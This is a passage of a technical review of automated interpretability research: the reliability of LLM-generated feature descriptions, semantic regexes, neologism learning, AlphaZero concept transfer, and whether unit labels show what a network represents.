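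Feature 2208 of Pythia is a clear example. All five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The description can't be responsible for a range like that, so the test excerpts probably are. (The lowest score came from the draw with the lowest average overall.)

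For changes of corpus, however, the similarity figures are misleading, because completely different descriptions can have a similarity close to the average. Feature 4081 of Apertus was described as being about titles and headings with the Pile, the ends of phrases with C4, passive constructions with Wikipedia, and assembly code with the collection of computer code. These descriptions have nothing obvious in common, but their average similarity was 0.81, and the overall average for changes of corpus on this model was 0.82.

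Scores can also stay high while the description changes completely. Another Apertus feature, 63699, got a different description from each of four corpora. The descriptions were about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements, and assembly code, and all four had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Someone who had used only one corpus would have seen one description with a good score and had no reason to suspect that the other three would do as well on other texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this illusion in BERT.

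The study compares only two explainers, both small commercial models, and uses one scorer and one layer of each language model. It also measures reliability, not validity. Low reliability is a serious problem for a score, but high reliability isn't enough to make the score meaningful. If a scorer rated each feature by the length of its name, the ICC would be 1.

### When the same model explains and scores

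In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of explainers, descriptions from larger models tended to score higher. Scores also depend on the scorer, and smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores, according to van der Ben and colleagues' review of earlier work. In the Neuronpedia results that Chen analysed, fuzzing accuracy averaged 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. This 0.05 gap is as large as many differences between explainers.

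To separate a model's effect as describer from its effect as scorer, two models would have to describe the same features and each score both sets of descriptions. None of these comparisons did this. An invented example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose model A scores its own descriptions 0.74 on average and model B's 0.70, while model B scores its own 0.70 and model A's 0.66.

Together, the two sets of descriptions average 0.72 when A scores them and 0.68 when B does, so A gives higher scores overall. Each set averages 0.70 across the two scorers, so neither model writes better descriptions. But a study that used only A as the scorer would report that A is the better explainer.

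Van der Ben and colleagues' results give a partial check on whether a model favours its own descriptions, since Gemini Flash scored both its own and GPT-4o-mini's. (One passage in their appendix names a different scorer, but the others name Gemini Flash.) Gemini Flash didn't clearly favour its own. In simulation, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions averaged slightly higher, with 0.75 against 0.74 on Pythia and 0.71 against 0.67 on Apertus. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could have reduced GPT-4o-mini's lead.

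The paraphrase results could have a similar bias, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but the ICC for detection rose from 0.82 to 0.87. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so these results don't establish whether using the same model for both tasks makes scores look more stable.

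Using one model to write and score descriptions can also hide faults in them. The model may use a vague phrase such as "formal or technical writing" for a particular kind of text, then recognise the same kind of text when it scores the phrase. The score would be high, although a person reading the phrase would expect something else. Shuffling the descriptions wouldn't reveal this, because the phrase does help that scorer.

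A weakness shared by the explainer and the scorer is harder to discover. Suppose one model has both roles and is bad at counting syllables, and a feature is active on words with three syllables. As the explainer, the model probably won't suggest "words with three syllables". If a person suggests it, the model will apply it badly as the scorer, and the description will get a low score. The feature will then look uninterpretable, even though the right description is short and easy to understand.

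## Restricted grammars and new words

The explainer models described so far write in ordinary English. Their descriptions of the same feature can be worded differently on each run and can include details that have little to do with what activates it. Researchers have proposed either restricting the explainer to a small formal grammar or adding new words to English.

### A grammar for descriptions

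*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for describing features of language models. The language is modeled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Its descriptions, called semantic regexes, are built from three basic parts.

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
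| lexeme | any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| field | anything related in meaning | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

Four modifiers combine or limit these parts. A sequence requires one part to follow another. Alternation, written as a vertical bar, means OR. A question mark makes a part optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context restricts a pattern to one kind of text, so a color word limited to politics matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

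One of their examples is a feature for the length of prison sentences. The prose description is "Mentions of time durations associated with prison sentences", followed by a remark that the lengths range from months to years. The semantic regex is

`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`

The inner part matches any length of time, and the context limits it to text about prison sentences, so the whole expression matches "spent four years behind bars" but not "spent four years living in California". It omits the remark about months and years, since that remark might make a reader wonder whether a ten-day sentence counts.

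Leaving out details helps only if they are irrelevant. For a feature that activates on the number 54, the regex is just `[:symbol 54:]`, while the prose description adds that the number indicates a year, a time or some other figure often associated with events. If the feature did not activate on a 54 in a telephone number, the prose would be more accurate.

The grammar restricts a description's structure but hardly restricts its words. A field can contain any phrase, such as "human rights legislation", so a description can still be vague. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that is active on famous musicians like Taylor Swift. A reader of that description would wrongly expect the word "guitarist" to activate the feature too.

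### How the grammar compares with prose

Boggust and colleagues tested the grammar on 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one trained on GPT-2 Small and two on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini was both the explainer and the scorer. They compared the regexes with prose from two standard prompts, one based on Bills and colleagues and the other on Paulo and colleagues. The scores below are averages over the three SAEs, calculated from the paper's results.

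| Score | Prose, Bills prompt | Prose, Paulo prompt | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature. Responsiveness measures how well the scorer's ratings separate activating excerpts from others. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits the subject model's output when researchers increase the feature's activation.

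The semantic regex grammar seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, at least with this explainer and scorer. The regexes have a lower average score than the Paulo prompt in 17 of the 18 comparisons (six scores for each of three SAEs). Boggust and colleagues also tested whether the regexes were at most 5% worse than prose, and report that the regexes passed in five cases, three of them for clarity. They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose, which is a fair summary of the comparison with the Bills prompt, apart from purity.

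The grammar may not cause all of this loss. The explainer saw 10 excerpts per feature when writing regexes and 20 with the Paulo prompt. GPT-4o-mini also had to learn the grammar from a short definition and four examples, and sometimes misread it. Using the stronger GPT-4o on 520 features of GPT-2 Small raised purity for both kinds of description but barely changed the gap, which was 0.12 instead of 0.13. Purity would also be low if the short expressions matched many excerpts that barely activate the feature.

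The regexes are shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for explanations from the Paulo prompt and 55 for those from the Bills prompt. Most of the reduction in length from the Paulo explanations is therefore possible in plain English with a less demanding prompt.

To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues described each feature five times, from different random samples of its activating excerpts. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for the regexes, 12.2% for the Bills prompt and 0% for the Paulo prompt. This test counts any change of wording as a difference, which puts longer descriptions at a disadvantage. The comparison with the Bills prompt is fairer because its descriptions are similar in length to the regexes, and the regexes are still much more consistent. Consistency helps in finding duplicate features. For example, two features active on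 the word "Advertisement" had different prose descriptions but the same regex.

In a user study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. Participants scored at least as well with the regex as with the prose on 9 of the 12 features. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who read its regex included "p.m." in their phrases. A participant who read the prose thought it meant any time in the evening and left out "p.m."

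Prose did better for a feature active on days of the week within full sentences. Its regex was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The researchers had picked features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study tests how well each format conveys a correct description to a reader. It can't show which format is correct more often.

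### Features the grammar does not fit

Boggust and colleagues built the grammar by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added a part whenever it captured a recurring pattern, and stopped when the grammar could describe every feature they had examined. This is good evidence that the grammar suits common features like those on Neuronpedia, but weaker evidence that it suits others, because they could not add parts for patterns that were rare or that they didn't recognise in the excerpts.

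The grammar has no NOT, so it can't directly express a feature active on "the" everywhere except in legal documents. It also can't require that a word repeat an earlier one, or that a bracket is still open. An explainer could write such a condition as an English phrase inside a field or context, but then the grammar adds nothing. Allowing free text there also makes full coverage less impressive, since a language that does so can describe almost anything. The grammar describes the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. Boggust and colleagues suggest that other languages could be designed to describe those effects.

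Regexes for later layers have more parts and more fields, which Boggust and colleagues take as a sign that features become more complex with depth. That may be true, and it agrees with earlier research. But the number of parts measures how complex a feature is in this particular grammar, so gaps in the grammar could also make regexes longer. A simple pattern that the grammar lacks may need a long expression, as the unit for vertical rails did when the search could only list objects.

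Alternation again raises the question of when a unit has one meaning. Boggust and colleagues describe `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` as a simple polysemantic feature. Another of their expressions joins `[:symbol and:]` and `[:symbol or:]`, but most people would call both words conjunctions. A third joins "fruit" and "Fruit" only because the grammar doesn't specify whether capital letters matter. All three have the same form, so someone still has to decide whether the alternatives belong together.

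The explainer is prompted to look for patterns that occur across all the examples and to use as few parts as possible, so a broad field can hide a second meaning, as a broad phrase can in prose. But symbols can help with features that respond to spelling. The feature that Paulo and colleagues described in terms of buffers and Buffy could become `[:symbol buff:]`, a single part, if the explainer detected the shared letters. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their language does not solve polysemanticity. For features that mix many things, it produces long lists of unrelated words and punctuation marks.

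### The argument for new words

A semantic regex still uses existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words are the problem. They start from the premise that some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ in detail.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use the example of a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017. Its activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The label is reasonable at first glance, but it can lead people to assume that the network's concept is the same as their own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write something like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways that nobody has worked out yet. They also want people to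 be able to use new words in sentences alongside ordinary language. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post that summarises this work and a later paper, calls existing human languages "not up to the challenge".

They consider the objection that the difference will disappear as models get larger, since models already handle more and more human concepts. They reply that networks will probably keep reacting to tiny changes in their input that mean nothing to people. They also expect superhuman systems to increase the difference, because such systems can do things people don't yet know how to do.

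*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) examined a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. This suggests that a machine can arrive at concepts much like ours without copying them from us, but it shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the human concepts. The program may still group positions differently. The result also doesn't show what else the program has learned.

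Another objection is that people don't need new words, because they can always combine existing ones into a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

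This reduces the claim to one about convenience, which is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Many of the bad labels in earlier sections also had good English alternatives. "Horizontal lines" and "shop window", for example, are ordinary phrases that were missing from a list. New words would matter most for units that people can't describe even in a paragraph, and it is hard to say how common those are.

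### Training a new word

To try the idea out, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added words to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma 2B. They gave the new word its own embedding, e, and adjusted only the numbers in it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

minimise over e the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y⁺ is a response that fits the intended meaning, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss L is low when the model assigns a higher probability to y⁺ and a lower probability to y⁻ than it did before training. The model processes prompts without the new word exactly as it did before.

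They trained three words. The first replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The unchanged model never met the length limits in their tests, and with the new word it met them much more often.

The second word is used to request varied answers. In the test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. The unchanged model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number within 100 tries was about 20%. The new word raised that chance substantially.

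Training these two words teaches the model something people want. Only the third word is meant to capture one of the model's own concepts, its notion of a good response. Gemma rated seven of its own responses to each question from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When the new word replaced "good" in requests for an "extremely good" response, Gemma gave the responses an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The "extremely good" responses tended to be effusive, and some of the "extremely not good" ones were refusals. The difference in ratings is modest, and it doesn't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have had the same effect.

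In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained words for seven kinds of response, including short, flattering and wrong answers. On a scale where 0% is the model's usual behavior and 100% matches the training examples, the new words averaged 92%.

They then asked the model what each new word meant. To check an answer, they substituted it for the new word in the prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, averaged 83%. The first synonym Gemma offered averaged 25%, and the best one 39%.

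The gap between 92% for new words and 83% for descriptions comes entirely from one of the seven concepts, using the word "like" very often, for which the new word scored 103% and the description 32%. Over the other six, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. The exception is easy to describe in English, but Gemma and the stronger model failed to find the description, so the gap doesn't show that new words do something descriptions can't.

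*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) directly compared new words with plain instructions on Mistral 7B, using the same kind of score.

| Intended response | New word | Plain instruction | Both new words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 95.5% | 94.8% | 84.5% |
| suitable for schoolchildren | 69.2% | 85.7% | 23.4% |

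The instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for answers suited to children. Combining the two new words worked badly, even though being easy to combine is supposed to be one of the main advantages of such words, perhaps because Park and colleagues had trained them separately.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three new words together, for responses that are short, contain numbers, or are more probable according to the model Gemini than a reference response. The third is the closest they come to a concept without an everyday name. The new word for it succeeded 67% of the time, against 28% for five examples in the prompt. For all three concepts at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. But for short answers alone, the examples did better (92% against 74%). Gemma-3-4B is also a small model, and it learned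 poorly from examples in another of their tests, where a much stronger model did quite well. None of these comparisons included a careful description in words, so they don't show whether one would have been enough.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the responses of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on the model as the original word but that people would see as unrelated.

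Some of the other odd synonyms may have a simpler explanation, because each new word started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Gemma may have been describing the starting embedding as well as what the training added. Training the same word from several starting embeddings would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting point.

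A description can also pass the substitution test by producing the behaviour without describing the same concept as the new word. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and sometimes to reply with random characters. It scored 127%, higher than the new word, because such replies are certainly wrong.

### Chess concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people concepts that only a machine had. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that could explain its plans. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. With z⁺ for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along a worse one, they searched for the vector v that had

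the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small makes most entries zero. The concept is then whatever v measures, and it has no name.

They kept only vectors that passed two tests. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept had to improve after training on some of those positions. In the second, directions found in AlphaZero's own games had to reproduce the vector better than directions found in human games.

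Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They saw no labels or explanations.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because with these numbers of gains and losses the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

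It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues point out that the solutions may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. In their experiments with the earlier version of AlphaZero, training on one concept helped more than training on random positions, but the grandmaster study included no such comparison. If the grandmasters had improved as much by studying solutions to unrelated puzzles, the gain would have had little to do with the particular concepts.

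The study tentatively supports the premise that machines can have useful concepts that people lack. It gives less support to the claim that people need new words, because the grandmasters apparently learned without them. Schut and colleagues say they avoided the need for a new language by using examples.

Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it directly. The advanced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice work. Each step is easy to describe in ordinary chess terms. But a second puzzle for the same concept involves quite different moves, and they admit it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The vector could stand for one concept that chess players have never named, or for a mixture of several familiar ones. The grandmaster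 who studied it went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, which is too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

### Referring to a concept and understanding it

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim state that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Their word for Gemma's concept of quality lets a person get responses that Gemma rates highly without knowing what those responses have in common. To find out, the person has to read the responses, and will probably describe them in existing words such as "effusive". The grandmasters, by contrast, may have learned to apply a concept that they had no word for.

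None of these experiments gave a new word to a neuron or an SAE feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead turns a feature's decoder vector into an explanation in ordinary language. In a sense, SAE features already have new names, such as "feature 2208", which have no misleading associations but also don't describe the feature.

A new word could even hide whether a unit is polysemantic. Suppose somebody coins "blick" for whatever activates the unit that MILAN described as responding to dog faces, though it also responds to cupcakes. By definition, "blick" covers exactly the inputs that activate the unit, so its IoU is 1. Somebody could coin such a word for every unit in every network, including untrained ones. If a vocabulary can include these words, a perfect score shows nothing about the unit.

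Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have a stricter standard for a successful word, which is that it should be useful in many contexts and the people who are supposed to learn it should be able to understand it. Researchers could test the second condition with an exercise based on the puzzles in the chess study. People would study some inputs that are "blick" and some that aren't, then predict which new inputs will activate the unit. If they do no better than people who studied inputs with shuffled labels, they have learned no more from "blick" than they would from a serial number. If they do well, they have learned something about the unit, although they might just have memorised "dog faces and cupcakes".

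## What a label shows about what a unit represents

A researcher who labels a unit "dog" could be making any of three claims. The *best-word claim* is that "dog" scored higher than every other word on the list. The *prediction claim* is that the unit will be active on new pictures of dogs and inactive on most other pictures. The *representation claim* is that the unit represents dogs for the network, so that later layers use its activation as a signal that a dog is in the picture.

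### Evidence for each claim

To claim that a label is the best word for a unit, we need only the scores of all the words on the same inputs, but we learn very little from it about what the unit represents. For example, "pool table" was the best word for a unit in La Rosa and Gilpin's bird network because they had scored the words on pictures of rooms.

Testing the prediction claim requires inputs that nobody used to choose the label. The test should check both whether inputs that fit the label activate the unit and whether inputs that activate the unit fit the label. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled two units "bathroom", but only one responded strongly to most new bathroom pictures.

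Even if a label perfectly predicts a unit's activation, that isn't enough to show that the unit represents the labelled concept, because the prediction concerns only what activates the unit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but later layers read only one of them. Any word from any vocabulary fits both units equally well, yet changing the activation of the unread unit has no effect on the network's output.

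Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, therefore sets two requirements for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The unread unit meets only the first requirement.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. To test for use, researchers should remove the information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if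 a model has to continue "the man with the children" and some activations carry the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. A shift from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had changed something else.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of less demanding theories, in which representation depends on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On the simplest version, a unit represents dogs if its activations reliably correlate with dogs, so the prediction and representation claims need the same evidence. But then the unread unit would represent dogs just as well as its twin, and saying that a unit represents dogs would no longer help explain what the network does.

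### Testing GPT-4's descriptions on new sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests both the prediction and representation claims for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. To test the prediction claim, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons.

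The researchers treated each description as standing for a set of words and phrases, and tested whether the neuron was active on all of them and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fit the description.

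On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions (recall). The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" and on part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

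So the descriptions contain information but predict activations badly. The recall test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations. If a neuron responded strongly to weekdays and faintly to many other things, a description that mentioned only weekdays would have low recall even though it was right about the strong responses. This doesn't explain the low precision, since "Thursday" should have activated the neuron at least slightly.

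Among these neurons, F1 scores and simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1. But all 300 neurons had simulation scores of 0.8 or more, so the result doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative over their full range.

Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their test, so the F1 score doesn't reflect this problem. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

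### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues tested the representation claim by changing activations and looking at the model's answers. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers run the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023 and record the neuron's activation. They then run the original prompt with the neuron's activation set to the recorded value. If the neuron represents the year for this task, the answer should change to 2001.

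They found no task in which swapping one neuron's activation had such an effect, so they tested groups. They chose neurons whose descriptions were about numbers, verbs, times or places. These descriptions made up 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting from the top of each ranking.

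Ranking the neurons by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as ordering them at random, except for descriptions about numbers. Even for numbers, it worked much worse than ranking the neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this second ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

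The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, but GPT-4's descriptions and their scores lost most of it. The comparison slightly favors the ranking by activation, because that ranking used the test inputs. Even so, the descriptions would have been almost useless for editing what the model does with verbs or capitals.

The failure of single-neuron swaps is harder to interpret. Even 20% of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and in the middle and later layers the researchers had to swap several layers at once to see an effect. If hundreds of neurons together represent the year, swapping one of them may change nothing. The result is evidence against the model storing the year in one neuron, but much weaker evidence against a given neuron helping to represent it.

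Freiesleben draws too strong a conclusion from similar evidence about image networks. In a follow-up to Network Dissection, removing a unit lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. A ResNet can have 37 units that match "airplane", and he infers that removing all of them would probably make little difference. But other units can compensate for a single missing unit only if they haven't been removed too. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that mattered for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at recognising ski resorts fell almost to chance.

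### Why activations don't settle the matter

Later studies have also found a gap between what activates a unit and what the unit does. Researchers usually choose which SAE features to boost or remove by picking those whose activations correlate with some behaviour, such as giving a correct answer. Guo and colleagues proved that, under broad assumptions, these correlations can't determine what boosting or removing a feature will do. Either change creates combinations of activations that ordinary inputs don't produce, so data from those inputs may contain no evidence of how later layers will respond.

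Their proof covers anything computed from activations and outputs on ordinary inputs, so it should also apply to labels chosen from that data. Such a label can suggest what an intervention will do, but only an intervention, or a calculation that uses the network's weights, can confirm it.

They then tried to predict whether removing a feature from one of four language models would make the right answer more or less likely. Predictions based on how activations are associated with the output got the direction right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output changes when an activation changes slightly, were right in 91–97%. The lower figures look worse than guessing because the activation-based method often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. It did so because it used only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features were never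 active.

In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. (The researchers chose this example after seeing their results.)

### Describing what a unit promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit by its effect on the model's output. A language model produces text by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, and a unit's activation raises some scores and lowers others. Their method VocabProj estimates these changes directly. With v for the unit's vector and W for the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores, it calculates

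w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest numbers in w belong to the tokens that the unit promotes most. A second method, TokenChange, increases the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most.

The evidence now comes from the subject model's own vocabulary, but an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, still writes the description from the list of tokens. Its usual wording can therefore affect the label.

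Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on activating texts. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts with the unit's activation turned up or down, and two more sets by doing the same with two other units. Gemini then picked the set that best matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

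The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first and the output test second. "Residual" SAEs were trained on the state that passes from layer to layer, and "MLP" SAEs on the output of the layers that contain the neurons.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2, residual SAE | Gemma-2, MLP SAE | Llama-3.1, residual SAE | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
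|---|---|---|---|---|
| activating texts | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| all three, one new description | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| all three descriptions joined | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Activating texts lead to better descriptions of what activates a unit, and promoted tokens usually lead to better descriptions of how it affects the output. But for the Llama-3.1 SAE, activating texts did as well as TokenChange on the output test and better than VocabProj. Combining the evidence worked best overall, but for neurons it barely improved results on the input test and did slightly worse than VocabProj alone on the output test.

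One of the paper's examples suggests why it helps to combine the texts that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes. The feature is active on phrases such as "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game", so a description based on these texts is about bidding and competition. The tokens it promotes are words for war in several languages. Together, the texts and tokens suggest that the feature promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "culture war", which neither would be enough to show alone.

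Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, each gave part of a fuller account, and for another 23%, the tokens pointed to a broader concept than the texts did. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so these percentages may not hold for features in general.

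Some of the gain from combining evidence may come from the longer descriptions it produces. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence with at least one activating token. The input test counts only the highest activation in each sentence, so a long description could score well even if much of it were wrong.

Promoted tokens can also describe features that have no known activating texts. The researchers took features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that nothing in its text collection had activated them, and used their promoted tokens to write new prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in residual SAEs and 9% of those in MLP SAEs. Most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token. A method based on activating texts could not have described these features using Neuronpedia's collection.

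The model's token vocabulary also has gaps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their methods to struggle with features that words don't express naturally, such as one for a position in the text.

### Missing words as measurement faults

"Bidding" and "war" are both reasonable labels for the same feature, so it isn't obvious which, if either, names what the feature represents. One view is that a unit represents something definite and a poor label is a measurement error, like a length read from a ruler marked only in whole centimetres. If so, labels should converge on the right answer as vocabularies improve.

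The best argument for this view is that corrections often work. For example, Bykov and colleagues changed a label from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text" by adding the missing concept. The argument for new words extends the same idea to concepts that people haven't named yet.

A label with a better score isn't necessarily closer to what the unit represents. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. A network's activation patterns pick out part of an extension. Most labelling scores also compare extensions, and only on the probe dataset, so they can't distinguish "pet" from "dog OR cat" if both apply to the same examples there. Adding words to a vocabulary produces better matches, but also more labels with tied scores.

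People may also have no word for the concept a unit represents. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture that is typical of sweaters and predicts them well, though people don't use it to recognise them. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts like this than concepts people use. A unit that represented that texture would probably be labelled "sweater", and there might be no everyday word that fits better.

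Collecting more inputs would settle many ties, as someone who holds the measurement view could reply. For example, a picket fence could test the vertical-rails unit. But any finite set of inputs leaves some labels tied, and the data give no reason to prefer one of those over another.

### "Monosemantic" and "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a similar point about evidence in general. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Until that time, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

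Such a word is easy to make up. In the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal, one neuron got the label "pool table" from ADE20K and "horse" from Pascal. We could define "poolhorse" as a pool table in an ADE20K picture or a horse in a Pascal picture. In each collection, the word covers exactly the same area as the winning label, so it gets the same score. If "poolhorse" were in the dictionary, the neuron could have the same label in both collections and seem consistent.

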